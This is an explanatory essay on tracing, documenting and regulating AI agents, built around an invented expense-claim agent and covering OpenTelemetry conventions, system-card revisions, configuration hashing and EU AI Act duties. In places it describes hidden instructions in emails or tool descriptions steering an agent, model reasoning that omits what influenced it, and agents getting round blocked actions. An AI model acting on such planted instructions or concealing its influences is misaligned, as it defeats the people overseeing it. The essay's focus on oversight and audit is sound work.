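The last column contains most of what an investigator would want to read. By default, a trace of the expense agent would record that it submitted a claim, but not the amount.

OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it can be sensitive, expensive to store and subject to regulation. A developer who wants it can put it directly on the spans, which suits testing. The developer can also store it elsewhere under separate access rules and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage in production when the data is sensitive or bulky, but has not yet documented a common way to write the reference.

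According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, Copilot in the VS Code editor exports model names, token counts and durations by default, but omits prompts and tool inputs unless the user changes a setting. OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is still in beta.

The tool's description is an exception, since the conventions recommend recording it. If the description of `submit_claim` included an instruction to prefer it to `save_draft`, the trace would preserve that instruction. A hostile description of a tool that the agent never called would appear only in the full list of tool definitions, which is not recorded by default.

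### The conventions are still in development

OpenTelemetry hasn't declared the agent conventions stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that the project moved them from its core collection to a separate repository in June, with core version 1.42.0. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August, and its status is "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms that the project no longer maintains the old page. Wang works at TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports such data, but he still warns customers against treating the names as final.

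Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the generative-AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and changed how software stores messages, because a separate event for each message had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP that let a client pass the trace's ID to a server. If both sides support this, the finance system's spans can join the same tree as the expense agent's.

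These changes can complicate an investigation. Software that already used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones. A company with two agents could therefore record the same fact under two names, and a search for one name would miss the runs recorded under the other. Adoption of the newer versions remains uneven, according to a talk description for Observability Summit North America (2026).

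### One run of the expense agent

In this invented run, the employee asks the agent to claim for a 410-euro hotel bill. Lines with an asterisk appear only if the developer has turned on content recording. The tree omits some routine attributes, such as the provider.

```
invoke_agent Expense Agent            start  0.0 s   length 31.3 s
│     gen_ai.agent.version = "2.3.0"
│     gen_ai.conversation.id = "conv_7f3a"
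│
├── chat model-a                      start  0.0 s   length  3.9 s
│     gen_ai.request.model = "model-a"
│     gen_ai.response.model = "model-a-2026-08"
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 6210
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool read_receipt         start  3.9 s   length  1.2 s
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_1"
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"amount": 410, "currency": "EUR"}
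│
├── chat model-a                      start  5.1 s   length  4.4 s
│     gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 6390
│     gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
│
├── execute_tool submit_claim         start 28.4 s   length  0.8 s
│     gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_2"
│     gen_ai.tool.description = "Submits a claim for one receipt. ..."
│   * gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"amount": 4100, "cost_centre": "T-20"}
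│   * gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"status": "submitted"}
│
└── chat model-a                      start 29.2 s   length  2.1 s
      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

Without the asterisked lines, this trace looks like a normal run. The agent read a receipt and submitted a claim, and no span has an error because the finance system accepted the claim. The asterisked lines show that the model made the mistake, writing 4100 after the receipt reader returned 410, so replacing the receipt reader would not have helped.

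The second model call ended at 9.5 seconds, and the claim was submitted at 28.4 seconds. The trace doesn't show whether the employee spent those 19 seconds reading an approval prompt or the connection was slow.

If the agent files the claim through a browser instead, the default trace is even less informative. Every click is a tool call, so an investigator might find a long row of `execute_tool click` spans with no way to tell what the agent clicked on.

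### What a safety reviewer would still need

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that OpenTelemetry's conventions have no attribute for a person's approval and no link between an approval and the action it authorised. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list has neither, though the project moved the list to a new repository and may have added them there since.

| Question about the claim | Closest thing in the conventions | What is missing |
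|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | None | The approver, the decision, the time and what the screen showed her |
| Under whose authority did the agent act? | The agent's name and ID | The person, the account and the access she had granted |
| Could anyone undo it? | None | Whether withdrawal was possible, how and until when |
| Did anything block an earlier attempt? | A model call that ends in `tool_calls` with no tool span after it | The reason, since a crash could look the same |
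| Which text led the agent to act? | The messages, on request | Which parts came from the user and which from a stranger's email |
| Which instructions was it following? | The agent's version, and the system prompt on request | A hash of the prompt |

Developers can add their own attributes, and OpenTelemetry's wider vocabulary has some for identifying users. But other companies' software won't recognize a developer's custom attributes.

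A useful approval record would need little more than the approver's identity, her decision, the ID of the tool call and the inputs she approved. If the record left out the inputs, an agent could show her a claim for 410 euros and then submit one for 4,100 under the same ID.

### Other trace formats

Some formats record more by default. OpenInference, which the monitoring company Arize AI maintains, builds on OpenTelemetry and defines its own span types, including one for guardrails. Its software records inputs and outputs unless the developer hides them. A company that switches between OpenTelemetry and OpenInference could therefore start or stop storing its employees' mail unintentionally.

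Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing models, logs each test's configuration, messages, tool calls and scores. When a test uses Inspect's approval feature, the log also records the approver and the decision, such as to approve, modify or reject the call. Complete logs are easier to keep for tests than for live products because test data seldom includes real people's mail.

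The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format comes from Harbor, a system for running agent benchmarks. It puts a whole run in one JSON file, which is convenient for comparing agents or training new ones. All these formats can show that the expense agent called `submit_claim`, but their defaults affect whether anyone can later find the amount.

### Can traces show why an agent failed?

People can find patterns by reading many traces. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), expert annotators closely read 150 traces from systems in which several agents work together. They identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them into faulty system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.88). The researchers then used a model to help label more than 1,600 traces from seven toolkits.

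Two of those groups concern how developers put the agents together, so a report on the underlying model would not have revealed them. But the traces came from a chosen set of toolkits and tasks, so the failure frequencies don't carry over to an expense agent.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than finding the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers then asked language models to find both. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

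Newer models may do much better. The definition of the decisive error is also hard to apply, because confirming that a correction would have made a run succeed requires running it again. The hotel claim is an easy case because the wrong amount appears in one span but not in the previous one. If the agent had chosen the wrong cost centre because of a note it saved in March, the cause would be in a different trace.

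### Is the model's reasoning reliable evidence?

Some models write out reasoning before they act, but an investigator often can't find it in the trace. The provider may return only a summary or nothing at all. OpenTelemetry has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens, but this shows only how much the model wrote. Wang also notes that the spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

Even a complete record of a model's reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. If the expense agent behaved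 the same way, an instruction hidden in an invoice could change its actions without appearing in its reasoning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When it made the clues complicated enough that a model had to work through them in writing to benefit, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence about a long plan than about a small influence on an answer.

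Both experiments used models that are now old, but the problem doesn't seem to have gone away. OpenAI found more recently that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. An investigator should treat the reasoning as a lead and check it against the tool calls and their results.

### Privacy, cost and control of the log

A full trace of the expense agent would copy parts of the employee's mail, possibly including her medical letters, into a system that engineers search every day. Tool inputs can also contain passwords and access keys. The company can reduce the risk by storing the inputs to `submit_claim` with the ID of the email behind the claim, and leaving the email itself in the mailbox. OpenTelemetry lets developers filter or shorten messages before storing them. But someone has to decide in advance what to keep, and may leave out the email with the hidden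 instruction because it looked irrelevant.

Storage can also become expensive, because each model call receives the conversation so far. Suppose a run has 40 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens. Storing the input of every call would take:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000 tokens

The conversation itself is only 40,000 tokens long, so storing each message once and referring to it would cut the volume by about 95%.

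Companies also save money by sampling, or keeping only some traces. If a company keeps a random 10% and five claims go wrong, the chance that it has no trace of any of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It could instead wait until each run ends and then keep every run that submitted a claim. OpenTelemetry recommends that software pass the content to any separate storage the developer has set up, even if the trace is not in the sample.

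Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the model's provider keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs. This limits what the provider can investigate, but customers can still keep traces on their own systems. They have more reason to do so, since nobody else will be able to reconstruct an agent's run.

The more serious objection is that whoever runs the agent also controls the log. Even an honest developer can leave gaps, because the conventions rely on developers to add spans for tools that automatic recording misses. If they miss one, the resulting tree would still look complete. A dishonest company could delete the spans it didn't like. Tamper-evident logging can expose later changes, but not an action that nobody recorded.

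An outside record can reveal actions missing from the traces. If the finance system received 41 claims from the agent's account but the traces contain only 40 `submit_claim` spans, one claim is unexplained. For the same reason, the log should be stored where the agent can't write to it, especially if the agent can run commands.

### From many traces to one card

The public will rarely see traces, and mostly shouldn't, given what they contain. A company could still publish totals. Suppose the expense agent submits 1,200 claims in a month and the accounts department corrects nine. The measured error rate is 0.75%, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The measured rate would come from real receipts, which a developer's tests can only imitate. It would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so the company should also state on the card how the department checks claims.

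The clearest example of this so far is OpenAI's replay of its employees' past coding tasks for the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI published the totals and a few examples but not the logs. Customers' rates may differ from those for OpenAI's staff, though the employees' tasks are still closer to ordinary use than invented ones.

Software could also write such figures into a card automatically, as Twilio's A2A extension does with response times.

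With OpenTelemetry's defaults, a company could fill in some safety-relevant fields of a card for the expense agent, such as the tools the agent has called and the model versions that answered. It would need to record more to give the share of claims that someone approved or the share with the wrong amount.

OpenTelemetry has attributes for scores that a separate evaluator gives a response, and a card could include their averages. But the scale depends on the evaluator. A score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so a card that includes an average must also define the scale.

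## How can documents keep up with an agent whose parts change after release?

A trace records one run, but the next run may use a different agent under the same name. Suppose the expense agent's maker tests version 2.3.0 in September and publishes its error rate. In October, the company that runs the finance server changes the last sentence of the `submit_claim` description from "Amounts must be in euros" to "Enter the amount printed on the receipt," because the server now reads the currency from the receipt and converts the amount. The expense agent's system prompt still tells the model to convert foreign amounts itself.

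The next morning the employee claims for a taxi ride that cost 90 Swiss francs, or 95 euros. If the model follows the system prompt, it enters 95. The server treats this as 95 francs and pays her about 100 euros. The agent's maker has changed nothing, so the version number, the A2A Agent Card and the published error rate stay the same. But the error rate no longer describes the agent, because it was measured before the server changed.

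### What can change, and who knows

| Part | Example of a change | Who knows | Where it may be on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model behind the same name | The model's provider | A new card or update, and the model name in each trace |
| Provider's safeguards | Some requests go to a different model | The model's provider | Occasionally the card's change log |
| System prompt | A new line asking for shorter answers | The agent's maker | The maker's own version history |
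| Control code and default settings | An update that drops old reasoning from the context | Whoever maintains the scaffold | Release notes and a version number |
| Tools on outside servers | A new description of `submit_claim` | The server's operator | The tool list, which holds only the current text, and traces |
| Permissions | The agent may now send mail | The IT department | The mail system's settings and logs |
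| Memory | A wrong cost centre saved in March | Often nobody | The memory itself |

Public documents mainly cover the first row. For the October change, the best evidence would be the tool descriptions saved in the traces. From these, an investigator could find the morning the wording changed, but only after the agent had already used the new version.

### Most log entries correct the document

Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without a change log. Over the next month it replaced the file with corrected copies, each with a longer log:

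| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 6 February | Specified that the desktop test was OSWorld-Verified, not OSWorld |
| 10 February | Linked to a new report on sabotage risk, corrected a score from 70.7% to 70.6% and reworded a safety commitment |
| 17 February | Lowered a score from 53.1% to 53.0% after finding three more cases of cheating |
| 6 March | Lowered two web-search scores, from 83.97% to 83.73% and from 86.81% to 86.57%, after a similar check |

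The score changes are tiny, and Anthropic deserves credit for logging them. But of the single-agent results on the web-search test, Anthropic rechecked only the best one in March, so the chart now compares a checked score with unchecked ones.

The more important change was to Anthropic's promise to write reports on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. In the launch copy, the promise covered "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Five days later Anthropic changed "models" to "frontier models" and said this accurately mirrored the promise in the Opus 4.5 card. That card's wording is narrower still, since it covers frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5. A reader with only the latest copy could learn from the log that the wording had changed, but would need the Opus 4.5 card to notice the missing "clearly".

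The log omits a change to Claude Code. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the product's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. The edition of the card that Anthropic issued two days later doesn't list this change and still describes high effort as the default, which remained true for developers who called the model directly but not for Claude Code users.

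Some corrections affect how a reader should understand a result. On the day it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It had also trained on the public test set, though the published scores came from a separate set it had not trained on. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" for one test, which means the agent could use more than 1M tokens to get its score.

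At least one entry records a change to the product itself. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic revised the card's description of the safeguards against misusing the model to develop advanced language models. Under the new version, a request that triggers the safeguards falls back to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote on the alignment of models under the old safeguards. A customer who asks for Fable 5 can therefore get an answer from another model, and a copy of the card saved on launch day is out of date about when that happens.

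OpenAI edits its cards on the web and lists the changes at the top. It published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September and revised it three times that month. On 22 September, it corrected the results of a health benchmark that it had run with the wrong configuration. The same day, it added an appendix with Astra's results on newer versions of the alignment tests, so the card now contains two sets of alignment results for the same model.

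The revision of 9 September mostly changed how readers should interpret the results. OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, and added that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. This applies to results such as the 0% of runs in which Astra tried to get round a blocked action. OpenAI also removed a chart of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a test will be graded, because it had caused confusion. Anyone who cited the chart in the first week would need a saved copy to show what it contained.

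Readers can't always tell which version of a document they have. Most links in Anthropic's list of system cards keep the same address and lead to whatever file is current. That suits a new reader but not an auditor who wants the text that a customer relied on in February. Bike4Mind, a company that builds on Anthropic's models, keeps its own copy of the 319-page card, according to its *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Buyers of the expense agent could also keep copies of its documents.

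### Which changes led to a new card?

| Change | What the developer published |
|---|---|
| Point release of a model (Claude Fable 5 to 5.1) | A full card, which Anthropic shared between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Wider access to a model family (GPT-5.6) | A card for the limited preview in June and another for the general release in July |
| New version under an old name (GPT-5.6 Sol, August) | A separate update document |
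| New models in an existing family (GPT-6 Sol and Luna) | An appendix to the Astra card |
| New agent product on an existing model (dots) | An appendix to the Astra card |
| New safeguard behaviour (Claude Fable 5) | An entry in the change log |
| New default effort in Claude Code | A notice inside the product |
| New line in Claude Code's system prompt | A blog post, after users had complained |

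The two companies write new documents when they release something, usually a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers a release to a small group of trusted partners, so even a limited release can lead to a new document. Four of the eight latest entries on OpenAI's safety site in late November were addenda or updates to earlier cards, but none of their titles mentions a change to a prompt or to control code.

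Changes to a prompt can affect safety directly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a confirmation policy that the company supplies in the system message, and it lists rapid policy updates as an advantage of this approach. If a new kind of mistake appears, OpenAI can make its agents ask for confirmation in those cases without waiting months for a new model. But a confirmation result in a card applies to the policy used in the test, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI has changed the policy since.

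### Three changes to Claude Code

The best-documented case of such drift comes from a developer's own investigation. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at its work. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes, none of which was a change to a model:

| Change | Start | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
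| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Faster answers, but users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug in the code that clears old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Worse coding |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, after its tests showed that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. It told users about the change in the product, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Any card's figures come from tests at particular effort settings, so they may not describe the product at other settings. For the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting available to users and its capability tests at the highest.

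The bug was harder to find. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide it, and finding the cause took over a week.

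The length limit was a line instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for weeks and found no regressions. Anthropic released the line on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users could not tell which of the two had changed the agent's behaviour. It later separated the two effects by running a wider set of tests with individual lines removed. On one of these tests, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

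Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code throughout would have had six configuration changes in 47 days, counting the corrections. Only some sessions triggered the bug, so users' experiences differed. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback.

InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, working outside Anthropic, measured the drift by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Anthropic's account confirms only some of her claims, though the symptoms match closely. An audit of past sessions can't by itself separate a change in the agent from a change in the tasks people give it, but this one shows that saved traces can reveal a change the developer's own tests missed.

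Small changes in performance are hard to detect by testing. Suppose the expense agent gets 90% of claims right and an update lowers this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, its maker would need a separate set of about 1,800 test receipts for each version. Testing both versions on the same receipts would reduce the number, but few companies are likely to do even that after changing a single line of a prompt.

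Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. It will also explain product decisions in posts on X and GitHub. These steps should catch more mistakes, but Anthropic didn't promise to update the system card when the scaffold changes. The omission may be reasonable, since Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days.

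### Pinning, hashing and listing the parts

Pinning is the simplest way to prevent a change. A developer can often request a dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, instead of a general name that the provider may later assign to a newer version. This keeps the model the same, but the scaffold can still change. The changes to Claude Code did not affect developers who called Anthropic's models directly, but did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. If the expense agent's maker had used that toolkit, a pinned model would not have protected the employee.

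Pinning also has drawbacks. Providers eventually retire old versions, and a developer who freezes all parts of an agent keeps their flaws. A company that copied OpenAI's confirmation policy into its own agent and never updated it would miss the rapid corrections that OpenAI wants to be able to make.

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders see changes. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its chat products in an archive that goes back to July 2024. For *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) used software to split the archive into one file per model and turn it into a version history, so he could compare the two prompts line by line. But the archive doesn't cover Claude Code, whose prompt contained the line that harmed coding.

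A developer can use hashes for parts that it can't pin or publish. The expense agent's software could hash each tool's name, description and input schema when the maker approves the tool, then recompute the hash at the start of every run and compare the two. On that October morning, the hash of `submit_claim` would have been different, and the software could have stopped before the model read the new sentence.

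MCP also lets a server notify connected clients when its list of tools changes. The notice doesn't include the new text, so the client has to request the list again and compare it with the old one. Unlike comparing hashes, relying on the notice requires the operator's cooperation, because a server may not support it and a dishonest operator could withhold it.

But a hash can't show whether a change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that stores dated copies of companies' documents with their hashes, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's GPT-5 card in September. According to its summary, only links to other pages had changed. A tool's description can change for equally trivial reasons. If the expense agent uses 40 tools and each has a 1% chance of changing on any day, the chance that at least one changes is:

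1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

It would be more practical for an agent to stop only when a tool that can submit, send or delete something changes, and to log changes to its other tools. If it stopped for every change, it would stop about every third day, and its maker would soon be tempted to approve changes without reading them.

A hash of a tool's definition also doesn't cover the code behind it. If the finance company had changed how the server converts currencies without changing the description, every hash would still have matched.

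A bill of materials lists the parts in a piece of software. Companies use these lists, for example, to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models as well as ordinary software, and a CycloneDX file can also list the outside services that a product uses. A developer could include the system prompt as a file with its own hash. However, developers normally produce the list when they build the software, so it would show that the expense agent uses the finance server, but not which description the server sent on a given morning.

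### A record of one exact configuration

The expense agent's software could write a short record at the start of every run, after it has loaded its tools. The hashes in this invented example are shortened:

```json
{
  "agent": "Expense Agent 2.3.0",
  "recorded": "2026-10-14T06:00:00Z",
  "model": "model-a-2026-08",
  "settings": { "effort": "high" },
  "control_code": "sha256:77f0...",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:4be1...",
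  "tools": {
    "finance.example.com/submit_claim": "sha256:a07c...",
    "mail.example.com/search": "sha256:19d4..."
  },
  "permissions": "sha256:c33e...",
  "memory": "snapshot-1014"
}
```

The maker has to keep the text of each prompt it hashes, or an investigator will know that the prompt changed but not how. It should also hash the prompt before the software inserts the date or the employee's name, because otherwise every run would appear to have a new prompt.

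The software can combine everything except the time and the memory into one identifier:

configuration ID = hash(agent, model, settings, control code, system prompt, tools, permissions)

An agent's memory changes in almost every run. If the configuration ID included memory, nearly every run would have its own ID, and nobody could count errors for a configuration. The software can store the memory snapshot with the trace instead.

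The ID lets readers compare error rates before and after a change. Suppose the agent submits 1,200 claims in a month and the accounts department corrects nine, as in the earlier example. If four of the errors are among the 900 claims before the tool's description changed and five are among the 300 after it, the error rate has risen from 0.44% to 1.67%. Five or more of the nine errors would fall among the last 300 claims by chance about 5% of the time, so this isn't proof that the new description caused errors, but somebody should read those five traces. A card that gave only the monthly average of 0.75% would hide the increase.

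The record covers only what the maker can observe. The model's provider can change a safeguard, or the finance company can change its code, without the record changing.

### When no company holds the whole record

Suppose one company supplies the model and the agent toolkit, a small software firm writes the prompt and sells the expense agent, the finance company runs the server, and the employer sets the permissions. After the taxi claim, each of them could truthfully report that its own part was working. The finance company's new description was accurate for its new code, and the software firm's prompt had been correct for the old description, but the combination, which nobody had tested, failed.

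Such a fault is harder to investigate than the faults in Claude Code were. Anthropic held the model, control code, prompts and release dates itself, and still needed more than a week to find the cause of one bug. For the expense agent, the model's provider may have kept no prompts because of a zero-retention contract. The finance company may not have saved its old description, and may never have heard of the expense agent. In the EU, somebody may also have to decide whether such a change is a "substantial modification", which has legal consequences.

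The software firm, or whoever runs the agent's control code, can best write the configuration record, because the tool definitions, the model's name and the toolkit's version all pass through its software and it can store them without anyone's permission. To keep up with changes behind other companies' interfaces, it needs their cooperation, which it could get through contracts. The finance company could agree to give a week's notice before changing how `submit_claim` works, or to publish the new behaviour as a separate tool, such as `submit_claim_v2`, and leave the old one running for a while. Small firms may not have the bargaining power to get such terms from a large model provider.

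The firm can also test the whole combination regularly. Each night it could give the agent 50 receipts with known answers and have it save drafts instead of submitting claims. Fifty receipts are far too few to detect a drop from 90% to 87%. But if ten were in foreign currencies and the finance server converted drafts the same way as claims, up to ten drafts would have had wrong amounts on the first night after the change.

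## What documentation do laws and official templates require, and does it fit agents?

After the taxi claim went wrong, four companies each held part of the record, and none had a duty to write a complete one. A law can fix this by requiring one company to keep specified documents. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, does this for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It places the duty on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The Act calls an organisation that uses the system in its work the deployer.

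The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for some systems and a year for others. The duties for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, already apply. The dates in this table come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| File | Who produces it | Who may read it | From when |
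|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities and the bodies that certify products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| Logs (Article 12) | The high-risk system, automatically | Provider, deployer and, on request, authorities | Same dates |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers | Same dates |
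| Model file (Article 53, Annex XI) | Provider of a general-purpose model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for builders (Article 53, Annex XII) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build systems on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model | Everyone | 2 August 2025 |

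The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Only the file in the last row is public, and it covers training data. A researcher or journalist who wants to know how an agent behaves still depends on what its developer chooses to publish.

### The technical file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical file before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The file must let authorities judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A small firm, such as the maker of the expense agent, may use a simplified form that the Commission must supply.

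The European Commission's copy of *Annex IV* lists nine items for a provider's technical file, and some require more than any system card contains. The provider has to justify its choice of performance metrics and include its test logs and all its test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Such a file for OpenAI's Operator would have shown whether the reported 92% recall was an average over categories, which the system card leaves unclear.

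Other items suit an agent less well. Suppose for a moment that the expense agent is high-risk and its maker has to fill them in:

| Item in Annex IV | Possible entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version | Files travel claims, version 2.3.0 | The version can stay the same while a tool changes |
| How the system interacts, or can interact, with outside software | Uses the mail and finance servers | One sentence might pass, or a full list of tools |
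| Third-party systems and tools used in development | The model and the agent toolkit | A tool that the customer connects later is missing |
| Human oversight measures | Approval before each claim | No item asks how often the agent fails to ask |
| Cybersecurity measures | Scans email for hidden instructions | No attack success rate |
| Relevant changes made by the provider | A new system prompt | The finance company, not the provider, rewrote `submit_claim` |

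The last row matters most because Annex IV is written as if only the provider changes the system, which is true of a medical scanner but often untrue of an agent. This item would not require the provider to document the October change to the tool description, even though that change made the agent pay out wrong amounts. Annex IV also requires a plan for monitoring the agent in use, and a good one might catch the errors later.

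Annex IV also requires documentation of foreseeable sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and of discrimination. Paying the wrong person doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, though it is one of the more likely mistakes for an agent with access to a bank account.

### Logs and instructions

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, monitor the system after release and notice when it has changed so much that it may need a new assessment. For most of these systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to record. Traces in OpenTelemetry's format could probably meet the requirement if the developer also recorded the content that the defaults leave out.

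The one exception is systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. They must log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Neither the Act nor OpenTelemetry's conventions mention logging who approved a payment that an agent made.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors would not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems share high-risk work. The paper attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, careless delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised, which system logs miss. This fits the case of an employee who repeatedly approves an agent's requests without reading them. But Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider could argue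 that ordinary logs are enough. Neither a court nor a finished standard has settled this.

The instructions for use go to the deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires them to give the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could lower it. They must also cover oversight measures, maintenance, any changes the provider planned in advance, and how to collect and read the logs. The expense agent's instructions would include a warning such as "may enter wrong amounts for receipts in foreign currencies". They would go to the employer, who is the deployer, but the Act doesn't list the employee among their readers, even though the mailbox is hers.

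### The model's own file

The software firm that sells the expense agent did not train the model, so it needs information from the company that did. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the model's provider to give such firms enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the Act classifies their model as posing systemic risk.

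Two annexes set out what the documentation must contain. Annex XI covers the file for the authorities, and its list starts with the tasks the model is for, its acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XI* page. Annex XII covers the documentation for the firms and begins similarly. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII* page includes an item on how the model interacts with hardware or software outside it, which is the closest the opening items of either list come to covering tools.

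The Transparency Chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), finished in July 2025, turns these lists into a Model Documentation Form, where companies that sign the Code can record everything in one place. On the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, crosses show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or the firms that build on the model. The model's provider must give those firms their items without being asked, but the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

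The form assigns different rows to different readers, a good design that agent documentation could copy. For example, tool lists and test results could go to the employer, and details of successful attacks only to a regulator. But the form describes a model, so even a fully completed one would not describe any of the expense agent's permissions.

### Is the expense agent high-risk?

An agent that only fills in an employee's own travel claims is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party certification under certain EU laws, or if it has a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers areas such as recruitment and managing workers, credit scoring, some insurance pricing, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and justice, and filling in an employee's own travel claims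 is not a listed use.

These articles therefore don't require the maker to provide a technical file, logs or instructions for use. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the Act places no obligations on minimal-risk systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would be minimal-risk.

The same agent would probably be high-risk if the employer had it read everybody's claims and rank staff by how often they seem to overclaim, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The model and most of the tools would be the same, and so would the risks that matter to the employee in the original version, such as a stranger's email steering the agent. But the law would require a file on those risks only in the ranking version.

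One duty that began on 2 August 2026 still applies to an unlisted agent, which must let people know they are dealing with AI. If the expense agent emails a hotel for a missing receipt, it should let the clerk know that a machine sent the email, unless that's obvious.

### What is a general agent for?

Most of this depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This definition is easy to apply to an expense agent. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT Agent, which can book a holiday, sort job applications or compare insurance quotes, depending on what the user asks for.

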